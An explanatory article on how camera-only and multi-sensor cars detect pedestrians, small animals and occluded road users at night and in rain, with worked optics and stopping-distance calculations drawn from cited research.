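# How camera-only cars detect small animals and hidden road users at night and in heavy rain

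## How a camera-only car detects people and animals

A camera-only car senses the road with cameras, without radar (which uses radio waves) or lidar (which uses laser light). A neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled pictures, picks out vehicles, people and animals in the camera images. Depending on the car, the software may use these detections to brake in an emergency, help steer while a driver supervises, or drive with no human at the wheel. Tesla is the best-known maker of camera-only cars. Other companies, including the robotaxi operator Waymo, combine cameras with radar and lidar.

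Cameras record light from the scene, so darkness and heavy rain degrade their images, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. Small animals are also hard to detect because they cover very little of the image. How much these problems affect driving depends on how the car processes the images and decides whether to brake.

### From the lens to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb at night, 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, light from the headlamps scatters off his coat and a tiny part of it enters the camera. The lens focuses that light onto the image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels. During the exposure, each pixel converts light into electric charge, which the chip then measures and records as a number. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Pixel counts vary between cameras. Waymo (2026) gives 17 megapixels for its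 newest camera and compares it with sensors of 5 or 8 megapixels.

Processing software then corrects colour and brightness, reduces random grain, and often merges a short exposure with a long one so that oncoming headlamps and a pedestrian's dark coat both stay within the image's brightness range. Brightening the image helps less when the coat reflects almost no light, because it amplifies the grain along with the pedestrian.

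The next step is the detector, the neural network that finds objects. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Roman, Sirjue and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. A two-stage detector proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, while a one-stage detector locates and classifies objects in a single pass and so runs faster. Both produce a list of boxes around patches of the image, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The possible labels come from the training data, so a detector trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists has no label for a hedgehog. Some systems therefore also estimate which parts of the space ahead contain a solid object of any kind.

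After the software draws a box around an object in the image, it still has to work out where the object is on the road. With one camera, it infers distance from clues such as apparent size and the point where the feet meet the ground. Size alone can mislead, because a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and calculates distance from the small shift between their images, roughly as human eyes do. Roman and colleagues point out that a detector can be highly confident about what an object is and still place it inaccurately, so the confidence score doesn't show whether the position is right.

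Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next. It predicts where each object should appear, matches the new boxes to those predictions and corrects its estimate of position and speed. At 30 frames per second, a car doing 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames, and a few frames are enough to show whether the pedestrian is walking into the car's path or standing still. The software can also keep tracking him if the detector misses him for a frame or two.

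The simplest braking rule divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. The car brakes if that time falls below a set limit and the two paths cross. For the pedestrian at 30 metres, the time is a little over two seconds. If the detector had first found him at 15 metres, only half that time would have been left. A self-driving car needs more than this rule. Waymo describes software that predicts several possible paths for every nearby road user, then plans the car's speed, lane and steering around them.

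### The confidence threshold

Detectors produce many weak candidates, so designers have to choose a confidence threshold, the score above which the car treats a candidate as real. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to a pedestrian under a street lamp, 0.4 to one in dark clothes beyond the headlamp beam, and 0.45 to a reflection on wet asphalt. A threshold of 0.5 discards both the reflection and the second pedestrian. Lowering it to 0.35 keeps the second pedestrian but also the reflection, and the car may brake for it. No threshold gets all three right, because the reflection scores higher than the second pedestrian, and only a better image or a better detector can change that.

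The discarded pedestrian is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. The puddle is a false alarm. Misses are dangerous, but a very low threshold would cause too many false alarms because the road ahead is empty nearly all of the time. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that raised a false alarm in only one frame out of 100,000 would do so about once an hour. If each false alarm led to hard braking, some cars would be hit from behind, and drivers would switch the system off.

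Designers can remove most brief false detections by requiring an object to appear in three frames in a row, though a car at 50 km/h travels about one metre during the wait. This helps less than multiplying the probabilities for each frame would suggest, because a puddle that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Designers can also set a lower threshold for a warning chime than for full braking, because a needless chime does little harm.

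Some customers experience false alarms. Subaru's *EyeSight Warranty Extension* lengthens the warranty on certain cameras and reverse-braking parts if an owner reports "phantom braking", where the car slows or stops for no reason, and the dealer can reproduce the fault. According to Subaru, the related class-action settlement includes about 3.4 million vehicles. That is the number of cars with the equipment, not the number that had phantom braking.

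### What other sensors measure

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, which gives the distance to an object. The change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the object's speed towards or away from the car. Radar works in the dark and performs well in rain, but it gives a much coarser outline than a camera does.

Lidar works similarly with laser light, timing the reflections to build a three-dimensional set of points. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but rain can scatter the beam.

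Thermal cameras form an image from the infrared radiation that objects emit, so a warm body can stand out from a cold road even without visible light. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes thermal cameras as an emerging technology for driver assistance.

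Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the car. In Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, for example, the radar supplies accurate distance and speed, and the camera supplies the type and size of the object. Fusion can also provide a backup. Stowe and colleagues note that a system with enough redundancy may work as well as before when one of its sensors partly degrades. This depends on the sensors having different weaknesses, because two identical cameras behind the same rain-covered windscreen would offer little protection.

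### Who is responsible for driving

The same miss has very different consequences depending on what the system is for.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes only when a crash looks imminent. Pedestrian AEB responds to people on foot. The human does all the driving, so if the system misses someone, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it. This gives designers some reason to set a high threshold, accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms.

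Supervised driver assistance steers and controls speed for long stretches while a human watches the road, ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), in the version private owners have used, falls into this category despite its name. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) classes it as a driver assistance system that "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras". A missed detection matters more in such a car than in one with only automatic emergency braking, because a driver who has watched the system drive well for an hour may be slow to notice a pedestrian it has not detected.

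In driverless operation, there is no human to catch the system's errors. The standards body SAE International rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Emergency braking by itself is Level 0, and combined steering and speed control under human supervision is Level 2. A Level 4 system drives without human backup, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds it is designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

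An operator can exclude heavy rain from the car's operating domain, but the car must then recognise when the rain has become too heavy. It does this with degradation detection, software that judges whether its cameras can still see well enough. Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that their assistance systems switch off when a self-check finds degraded performance, which is reasonable if an attentive driver can take over. A robotaxi has to slow down or find a safe place to stop instead. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's degradation detection warns drivers in time.

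### Which cars rely on cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach* dates the removal of radar to 2021 for the Model 3 and Model Y and to 2022 for the Model S and Model X. Some older cars still have a radar unit, but that doesn't necessarily mean they use it to drive. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that version 9 of the FSD software dropped radar input, and a later Tesla service bulletin shows technicians how to disconnect the unit.

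The company's driverless car, the Cybercab, also uses only cameras for perception and has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026). It has run in a limited robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since September 2026. Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026) reports that private buyers have been able to order one since November.

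Subaru's EyeSight name no longer shows whether a car is camera-only. EyeSight brought stereo cameras to American driver assistance in 2012, and according to the 2024 Outback manual, it still uses camera images for the view ahead and radar only for vehicles close to the rear. The 2026 Outback Touring and Touring XT, however, combine the cameras with millimetre-wave radar, satellite positioning and detailed maps to allow hands-free motorway driving (Subaru, 2026). The Premium, Limited and Wilderness versions keep standard EyeSight, according to Subaru's *EEA-26 Product Enhancement FAQs* (2026).

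"Camera-only" can safely describe the forward view of the American Honda Civic, but not every Civic. For the eleventh generation, Honda replaced a radar and a camera with one wide-view camera. The repair-training organisation I-CAR tells American repairers that Civics from 2022 onwards have no millimetre-wave radar behind the front bumper. In Britain, however, Honda's *Explore the Civic's safety features* lists radar among the car's sensors.

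Waymo's current hardware combines all three main sensor types, with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives the same numbers for the Ojai, which is replacing Waymo's older Jaguars, which have 29 cameras each. A Waymo vice president called the lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025), whereas Tesla is betting that good enough software makes them unnecessary.

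### Light, pixels and line of sight

A camera can fail to detect a road user for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Sometimes too little usable light or contrast reaches the sensor. A person in dark clothes against a dark verge may differ from the background by less than the random grain in the image, and heavy rain lowers contrast by scattering light and covering the glass with drops. Stronger headlamps, a more sensitive sensor or a clean lens can help. The case for adding other types of sensor is also most straightforward here, because lidar and radar supply their own illumination and a thermal camera needs none.

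Even in perfect light, a small animal can cover too few pixels for the network to recognise it. A cat at 60 metres may be only a handful of pixels high, which leaves little shape to work with. Roman and colleagues list small objects among the persistent weaknesses of one-stage detectors. A higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view would help, as would training images that include animals. Brighter headlamps would not put more pixels on the animal. Adding a lidar may or may not help, because its laser points also spread apart with distance and only a few might land on the cat.

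A car cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van if no light from the child reaches the camera, and a better image sensor or neural network would not help. The van also blocks laser pulses, the child's body heat, and the direct path of radar waves. A sensor mounted higher or further forward may get a view past the van slightly earlier. Otherwise, the car has to slow down before anyone appears or get information from another source, such as a street camera.

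## What optics predict for darkness, rain and small animals

A camera can fail because too little light reaches it from a road user, or because the road user covers too few pixels to be recognised. Basic optics gives rough numbers for both problems. It can also show how much of the trouble in rain comes from the air and how much from water on the glass.

### Shot noise and a dark coat

Light arrives as photons at random moments, so the number a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next. If the average is 100 photons per exposure, a pixel may collect 92 in one exposure and 111 in the next. The typical variation is the square root of the average, in this case 10. Engineers call this variation shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would have it, because the randomness is in the light.

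A pixel converts photons into electrons, and the chip adds noise of its own. Heat frees some electrons without any light. This is the dark signal, and it grows with temperature and exposure time, as *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) sets out. The circuit that measures the charge also makes a small random error, called read noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes account of all three:

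SNR = S / √(S + D + σ²)

Here S is the number of electrons from the scene, D is the dark signal and σ is the read noise, all in electrons. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (Gnanasambandam and Chan, 2021) derives the formula without D and gives a read noise of 2 to tens of electrons for ordinary sensors. In bright light, S is much larger than the other terms, and the signal-to-noise ratio is close to √S. In near-darkness, σ² dominates, so halving the light halves the ratio.

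*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) treats a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 as acceptable, which requires at least 100 photons per pixel even with a perfect sensor. Pixels often receive fewer in night driving. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation of driving scenes, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate that large parts of a night scene, with a brightness of 1 to 10 candelas per square metre, give a few dozen photons per pixel with a 16-millisecond exposure and a lens of about f/4. A dark coat is much dimmer, at about 0.16 candelas per square metre if the headlamps put 10 lux on it and it reflects 5% of that. An f/2 lens makes up some of the loss by letting in four times as much light as an f/4 lens, so 20 electrons per pixel is a reasonable working figure for the coat at 30 metres, though it may be too high.

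But to find the pedestrian, the detector needs a difference in brightness between the coat and whatever is behind it. Suppose he is in front of a hedge that reflects 50% more light than the coat. The table uses a dark signal of 5 electrons and a read noise of 5 electrons. Its last column gives the difference in signal between one coat pixel and one hedge pixel, divided by their combined noise.

| Light on the coat | Electrons from coat | Electrons from hedge | SNR of coat | Difference ÷ noise |
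|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2,000 | 3,000 | 44 | 14 |
| Street lamp | 200 | 300 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Headlamps, 30 m | 20 | 30 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Headlamps, 60 m | 5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

At 30 metres in the headlamps, the difference between the hedge and coat pixels is about the size of the noise, and the hedge pixel comes out darker than the coat pixel roughly one time in six. At 60 metres that happens about two times in five. The hundredfold drop from daylight is realistic. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026), the low-light frames of a driving dataset are 6.7 stops (about a hundredfold) darker than the well-lit ones, although the two sets show different scenes.

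A detector may still detect the pedestrian at 30 metres, however, because it works on whole patches of the image. Averaging N independent measurements improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, so a faint object can stand out if it covers enough pixels.

### How distance counts twice

The height of an object in the image follows from similar triangles:

pixel height = focal length in pixels × object height / distance

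A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view has a focal length of about 2,060 pixels. An adult 1.7 metres tall therefore appears 117 pixels high at 30 metres and 58 at 60 metres. A cat 0.25 metres tall appears 17 pixels high at 30 metres and 9 at 60.

At night, distance also reduces the light that reaches the pedestrian, because the headlamp beam spreads out. At twice the distance, each part of the coat receives a quarter of the light, and the coat covers a quarter as many pixels. The total light that the camera collects from the pedestrian therefore falls to a sixteenth, or with the fourth power of distance. The same law appears in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), by Jobert, Delubac and colleagues at the thermal-sensor maker Lynred and the glassmaker Saint-Gobain. Under this law, doubling the power of the headlamps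 extends the distance at which the camera collects a given amount of light by only 19%.

Conditions on real roads can be better or worse than the law predicts. Under even street lighting, the coat is equally bright at any distance, and only the number of pixels it covers falls. Dipped headlamps give a distant pedestrian less light than the law predicts because they point downwards, so the shoes may be bright while the chest is nearly dark.

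The next table combines the two effects for an adult half a metre wide and a cat 0.45 metres long, seen from the side. It assumes that each fills half of the box around it and that the cat is as dark as the coat.

| Object and distance | Height in pixels | Pixels covered | Total electrons | Outline's contrast ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 30 m | 117 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 43 |
| Adult, 60 m | 58 | 500 | 2,500 | 7 |
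| Cat, 30 m | 17 | 265 | 5,300 | 16 |
| Cat, 60 m | 9 | 66 | 330 | 2.4 |

A contrast of 2.4 times the noise is too low to distinguish the cat reliably by contrast alone. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has room for about 31,000 patches the size of that cat, and noise would make a couple of hundred of them stand out as strongly in every frame. A detector with a threshold low enough to report the cat would also report many of those patches, unless it could recognize the cat's shape, and nine pixels can show little detail of legs and a tail.

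The number of pixels a network needs has to be found by testing. Jobert and colleagues use about 20 pixels of height for a pedestrian in a thermal image and call this rule conservative. In their field trials, 10 to 15 pixels were enough at a confidence threshold of 80%. If 20 pixels were also right for an ordinary camera, the adult would be large enough at up to 175 metres and the cat only at up to 26. With 10 pixels, the cat's distance would rise to about 52 metres. The true distance for a cat at night could well be shorter, because these pixel counts are for pedestrians, and a warm body on a cold road has a clearer outline in a thermal image than a cat on wet leaves has in an ordinary one.

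A higher-resolution camera records the cat with more pixels. But if the lens and sensor stay the same size, doubling the resolution in each direction leaves each pixel with a quarter of the light, so read noise is larger relative to the signal. A thermal camera doesn't depend on headlamps, so the fourth-power law doesn't apply to it, but its pixels are usually coarser. With the 640-pixel-wide thermal camera in Jobert and colleagues' trials, the cat at 30 metres would be only about 10 pixels high.

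### Longer exposures and oncoming headlamps

Lengthening the exposure from 16 to 40 milliseconds multiplies the electrons by 2.5, at the price of more motion blur.

Motion blur hardly matters for a pedestrian crossing the road at walking pace 30 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, he moves about 4 pixels during a 40-millisecond exposure, and he is 34 pixels wide. A cat running at 5 metres per second at the same distance smears over 14 pixels, nearly half its body length. The blur is worst when the car itself turns, as it does at junctions, where many pedestrians cross. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene moves across the image at about 720 pixels per second, and a 40-millisecond exposure smears everything by 29 pixels.

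Adding several short exposures together still produces motion blur unless the software first shifts the frames to follow the motion. *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026) demonstrates this in scenes that include night driving. As more frames are added, the noise falls, but eventually the blur grows.

Oncoming headlamps can exceed a camera's dynamic range, which is the ratio between the most electrons a pixel can hold and its noise in darkness. The sensor model in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* has a maximum of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 5, for a range of 2,000 to 1. According to Liu and colleagues, headlamps can be 100,000 times brighter than dark areas near them in the scene. If the dark area gives a pixel 20 electrons, the lamp would give it two million, which is 200 times what it can hold. An exposure short enough for the lamp would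 give a pixel in the dark area an average of one electron every ten frames.

Sensors that combine several exposures or sensitivities can cover much of this range, but some of the lamp's light still reaches the wrong pixels. Dust and scratches scatter it, and the surfaces of the lens elements reflect it back and forth. According to Liu and colleagues, the reflection from any one pair of surfaces is typically less than a ten-thousandth of the source. If the lamp produces a signal of two million electrons, that could still add 200 stray electrons to a pixel, ten times as many as the coat supplies. Software can subtract an even haze but not its shot noise, which is about 14 electrons here, more than the 10-electron difference between the coat and the hedge.

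Liu and colleagues compared phone photographs with simulated images, each showing a cyclist or motorcyclist with headlamps behind, at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The riders became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, until at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlamps covered much of them. A pedestrian well away from the lamps would have been easier to see at the longer exposure, so no single exposure suits the whole image.

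### Stopping distances

Whether this is good enough depends on the car's stopping distance, which is the distance covered before the brakes take hold plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Jobert and colleagues allow 1 second for an automatic braking system to react and assume a deceleration of half of gravitational acceleration, about 5 metres per second squared. The table uses the same 1 second, with 5 metres per second squared for a wet road and 8 for a dry one. Its last column is for the dark-coated adult lit by headlamps.

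| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Adult's height in pixels | Cat's height in pixels | Adult's contrast ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 26 m | 135 | 20 | 62 |
| 50 km/h, wet | 33 m | 106 | 16 | 33 |
| 100 km/h, dry | 76 m | 46 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 100 km/h, wet | 105 m | 33 | 5 | 1.3 |

At 50 km/h, the adult should be detectable in time, with a good margin. The cat barely reaches 20 pixels on a dry road and falls short on a wet one. At 100 km/h, the cat is far too small to detect in time.

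The adult is large enough to detect even at 105 metres, but too little light reaches the camera from him, and each pixel on his coat collects fewer than two electrons. If the car first detected him at 60 metres, it would still hit him at about 76 km/h on the wet road. Main beam would provide five times the light, raising the contrast at 105 metres from 1.3 to about 6 times the noise. Slowing down would help too. All these distances assume that the road user is in plain view from the start.

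### Rain in the air

Rain weakens contrast in two ways. Drops deflect some of the light on its way from the pedestrian to the camera, and they scatter other light into the camera's view. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, give the standard equation, which adds a veil of scattered light to a dimmed image of the scene. The contrast that remains at distance x is

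C = C₀ e^(−σx)

where C₀ is the contrast without rain and σ now stands for the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light.

Montero-Martínez and García-García (2025), in *The influence of rainfall on the extinction coefficient*, measured heavy rain at two sites in Mexico. They found an extinction coefficient σ, per kilometre, of 0.11R^0.88 at one site and 0.12R^0.81 at the other, where R is the rainfall rate in mm/h. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, use 0.312R^0.67 to add artificial rain to photographs. The formulas differ because the mix of small and large drops varies between storms, but they give similar results at 50 metres: rain of 10 mm/h removes 4 to 7% of the contrast, 50 mm/h removes 13 to 19%, and 100 mm/h removes 22 to 29%.

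Even these figures are probably too high for a car camera. For drops much larger than the wavelength of light, about half of the light counted as lost only bends very slightly around the drop. A 1 mm drop deflects this light by around one pixel in the example camera, so much of it still lands roughly where it should.

At night, headlamp light crosses the rain twice, out to the pedestrian and back. For this round trip, the formulas give a loss of 25 to 35% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away in rain of 50 mm/h. That loss is noticeable, but smaller than the 75% drop in light per pixel when a pedestrian in dry air moves from 30 to 60 metres away. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from weather records, that most rain or snow leaves visibility above a kilometre and the main problems come from mist and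 sheets of water. The formulas don't include the spray behind a lorry, which can be far denser than the rain.

Drops close to the camera show up as streaks, but Tremblay and colleagues calculated that in rain of 50 mm/h only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more. The rest merge into a thin haze. A drop falling at 8 metres per second, 4 metres from the example camera, crosses about 66 pixels during a 16-millisecond exposure, which spreads its light thinly.

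Headlamps make the streaks worse. A drop 3 metres in front of the lamp receives 100 times as much light as a pedestrian at 30 metres, and reflects some of it back towards the camera. The effect depends on where the lamps are relative to the camera, because a camera high behind the windscreen looks over the brightest part of the beam for the first few metres. A streak lasts about one frame (Bahnsen and Moeslund, 2018, *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance*), so it seldom hides the same part of a pedestrian twice.

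### Water on the glass

A drop on the windscreen is a bigger problem. It can stay for seconds or minutes, and it acts as a small lens that bends light away from its correct place in the image. A car also collects more water the faster it drives. In *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022) simulated this in a wind tunnel. They assumed that a forward-facing surface receives 1.4 times the natural rate of rain at 50 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. Simple geometry gives only about 3.5 times for an upright surface at 100 km/h, if drops fall at 8 metres per second, so the multiplier is uncertain. Little of the image stayed in focus in their heaviest rain at the highest speed, but the camera sat behind a flat plastic cover with no wiper.

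Jobert and colleagues placed single drops on a windscreen, directly in front of a pedestrian's image. The detector's confidence was above 95% without a drop and fell below their 80% threshold with drops larger than about 3 mm. The image had already lost much of its sharpness with drops of about 2 mm.

The size of the lens opening explains these numbers rather well. The camera had a focal length of 5 mm at f/2.2, so its opening was about 2.3 mm wide. All the light it collects from a distant pedestrian passes through a patch of windscreen about that wide. A 1 mm drop covers 19% of the patch, a 2 mm drop covers 77%, and a 3 mm drop can cover all of it.

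If the light that passes through a drop does not help form the image, one 1 mm drop on the glass reduces contrast about as much as the 50 metres of air between the car and a pedestrian in rain of 50 mm/h. A 2 mm drop reduces it as much as 350 to 520 metres of that air. Because the drop is so close to the lens, it also blurs a wide area. A 3 mm drop on glass 5 centimetres from the lens affects a patch up to about 200 pixels across, while an adult at 50 metres is only 70 pixels tall.

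Water on the windscreen impairs the view more than rain in the air, unless the wiper keeps up. If 100 mm/h of rain reaches the glass, about five 1 mm drops land on each square centimetre every second. A good wiper that passes once a second keeps most of the view clear most of the time, and rain in the air then causes most of the remaining loss, which is modest. A worn wiper leaves drops and a film behind. *Measuring the effect of the rainfall on the windshield* reports a laboratory test in which the amount of rain and the wear of the wipers both affected how well 40 people could see under simulated night driving, and a camera behind the same glass has the same water in front of it.

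An experiment with an exposed camera supports the comparison. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) blew air across the lens during real rain. The share of frames in which the software detected a pedestrian rose from 8.3% to 41.6%. The air jet did not remove the rain between the camera and the pedestrian, so water on the lens must have caused a large part of the misses, provided the rain was equally heavy in both recordings. The test used only 100 seconds of video in each condition.

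### Wet roads

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters headlamp light in all directions, including back towards the car. A film of water makes the road more like a mirror. The line of sight from a camera 1.3 metres above the road meets the surface 50 metres ahead at an angle of about 1.5 degrees. At that angle, smooth water reflects around 85% of light, compared with 2% of light from straight above.

On a wet road, most of the car's own headlamp light reflects forwards, away from the car, so the road looks black. The lamps of oncoming cars are visible both directly and as long bright streaks on the ground. These reflections may hide a pedestrian's legs, but legs that appear dark against a bright streak may stand out better than they would on a dry road. Bahnsen and Moeslund note that reflections can also cause false detections.

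All this can happen after the rain has stopped. When Li and colleagues tested a car camera on a track, its average error in the sideways position of other vehicles was largest on a wet road in daylight with no rain falling. Simulations often omit the effect, and Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that their physical model of rain leaves out wetness and reflections.

### What a trained network can recover

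The calculations treat the pedestrian as an evenly dark shape in front of an even hedge, in a single frame. A trained network can use more information. White trainers, a pale face or a reflective strip can be many times brighter than the coat, and a person who is invisible against a hedge may cross in front of a lit shop window. Cats have a reflective layer behind the retina that sends headlamp light back towards its source, so their eyes can appear as two bright points long before their bodies are visible. This helps only if the network has learned from its training images what two bright points near the ground tend to be.

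Context also helps networks recognise faint shapes. A faint upright smudge on a zebra crossing is more likely to be a person than the same smudge in a hedge, and networks learn such patterns from their training data. This can make them more likely to miss a pedestrian in an unusual place, such as the hard shoulder of a motorway.

Successive frames add information, and averaging nine of them would improve the signal-to-noise ratio threefold, raising the signal from the cat at 60 metres from 2.4 to about 7 times the noise. At 30 frames per second this takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres, and the software has to line up the frames even though both the car and the cat have moved. Averaging removes rain streaks well because they change from frame to frame, but it does little about the texture of a hedge or a drop on the windscreen, because these persist across frames.

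## What geometry predicts for people hidden behind vehicles or foliage

When a parked van hides a child, no light from the child reaches the camera. Whether the car can stop once the child steps out depends mostly on its speed and on how much space it left beside the van.

### What hides a road user

Engineers call a road user occluded when a vehicle, foliage or another object blocks all or part of the camera's view of them. Under partial occlusion, a head may be visible above a bonnet, legs below a bumper or parts of a body between leaves. Detectors miss partly hidden people more often than fully visible ones.

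A few centimetres of height can determine whether a camera sees someone behind a vehicle. The example camera from the optics calculations is 1.3 metres above the road. If a hatchback with a roof 1.45 metres high is 15 metres ahead, and a 1.7-metre adult stands a metre behind it, the top 24 cm of the adult shows over the roof. That is 31 pixels, compared with 219 for the whole body. A 1.2-metre child in the same place is out of sight, although the top 22 cm would show over a bonnet 1 metre high. A delivery van hides both of them completely.

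The car's own bodywork also hides part of the road. If the camera is 1.8 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 0.8 metres high, it cannot see a cat sitting less than about 2 metres in front of the bumper. It never sees the space under the car, and neither does a lidar on the roof. KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat, was under a Waymo robotaxi when it pulled away in 2025. Cameras low on the bumper can shrink the blind area in front. To account for an animal under the car, the software may have to keep a record that it walked in and did not come out.

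### The safe speed for passing a van

Suppose a child steps out at speed u and has to cover a distance y from the edge of the van to the car's path, which takes y/u seconds. The car is approaching at speed v and is a distance d from the crossing point when the child comes into view.

If d is less than vy/u, the car goes past before the child arrives. If d is greater, the car has to stop, which takes vt + v²/(2a) metres, where t is the reaction time of the whole system and a is the deceleration. The hardest case is a car that only just fails to get past first, at d = vy/u. To stop in that distance, it needs

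vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vy/u

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest speed from which the car can always stop in time:

v ≤ 2a(y/u − t)

If the gap is 1.5 metres and a child moves at 2 metres per second (a slow jog), the child reaches the car's path in 0.75 seconds. With braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 6.3 metres per second, or about 23 km/h. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

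| Change from the example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 23 km/h |
| Reaction in 0.5 s | 13 km/h |
| Reaction in 0.1 s | 33 km/h |
| Instant reaction | 38 km/h |
| Wet road (5 m/s²) | 16 km/h |
| Gap of 1 m | 10 km/h |
| Gap of 2 m | 35 km/h |
| Gap of 2.5 m | 48 km/h |
| Child running at 10 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Cat running at 5 m/s | 0 km/h |

Each tenth of a second saved in detection raises the safe speed by about 5 km/h. Even a car that reacted instantly could not safely pass the van at more than 38 km/h, so better sensors alone would not make 50 km/h safe. An extra half-metre of space raises the safe speed by about 13 km/h, as much as reacting a quarter of a second sooner. No speed is safe with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds or more, which is typical of human drivers.

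A car travelling above the safe speed can still slow down before it hits the child. In the hardest case, it would hit at 37 km/h if it had been doing 50, and at 15 km/h if it had been doing 30. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive a similar speed limit and compare it with European rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who comes out from behind something. They think this is physically impossible in some situations, and the example supports their view, since the car doing 50 km/h slows by only 13. They also point out that a child can run into the side of a car, even a stationary one, so getting past first does not guarantee safety.

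The camera's position matters a little. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide, passes 1 metre from the van, and has its bumper 4 metres short of the van's front end. A camera in the middle of the windscreen, 2 metres behind the bumper, would first see a child half a metre wide about 16 cm before the child drew level with the van's side. A camera on the front corner furthest from the van would see the child 35 cm before that point, about a tenth of a second earlier.

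Lidar and radar may also shorten the reaction time, but Waymo's cars, which have both, have still hit road users who came out from behind something, including a child in Santa Monica in 2026. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three earlier collisions, in which a bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist and an SUV hid a turning car. The injuries were minor.

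### Planning for people who may not be there

The planner is the software that chooses the car's speed and path. An occlusion-aware planner first identifies the parts of the road and pavement that the sensors cannot see. It then places an imaginary road user at the edge of each unseen area and computes everywhere that person or vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, given an assumed top speed. It looks for a speed and path that would let the car stop in time. It repeats this several times a second, and removes the imaginary road user once the camera can see that the space is empty. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, turn the possible positions of unseen vehicles into speed limits and have tried the method on real vehicles at junctions.

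The planner can also move the car sideways, away from the van. The child then has farther to go before reaching the car's path, and the camera has a better angle past the van. Graubohm and colleagues consider this the most important measure where the road has room.

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulates a pedestrian walking out from between two parked cars at 0.84 metres per second. A planner that keeps track of unseen areas has already slowed when it detects the pedestrian at 6.5 metres, and it lets them cross. A planner without this ability is still at its original speed when it detects the pedestrian at 5 metres, and it swerves past with 0.3 metres to spare.

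Sometimes the car has already seen the hidden person, such as a cyclist who then rides behind a bus. A system that relies only on what is currently in view plans as if the cyclist were gone. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) describes a model that keeps an estimate of where such a road user probably is. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary driving model plans a path straight through the hidden road user's future position, while the BeyondSight model leaves extra room. This kind of memory could help with a cat that walks under the bumper, but not with a child the car has never seen because a van was in the way.

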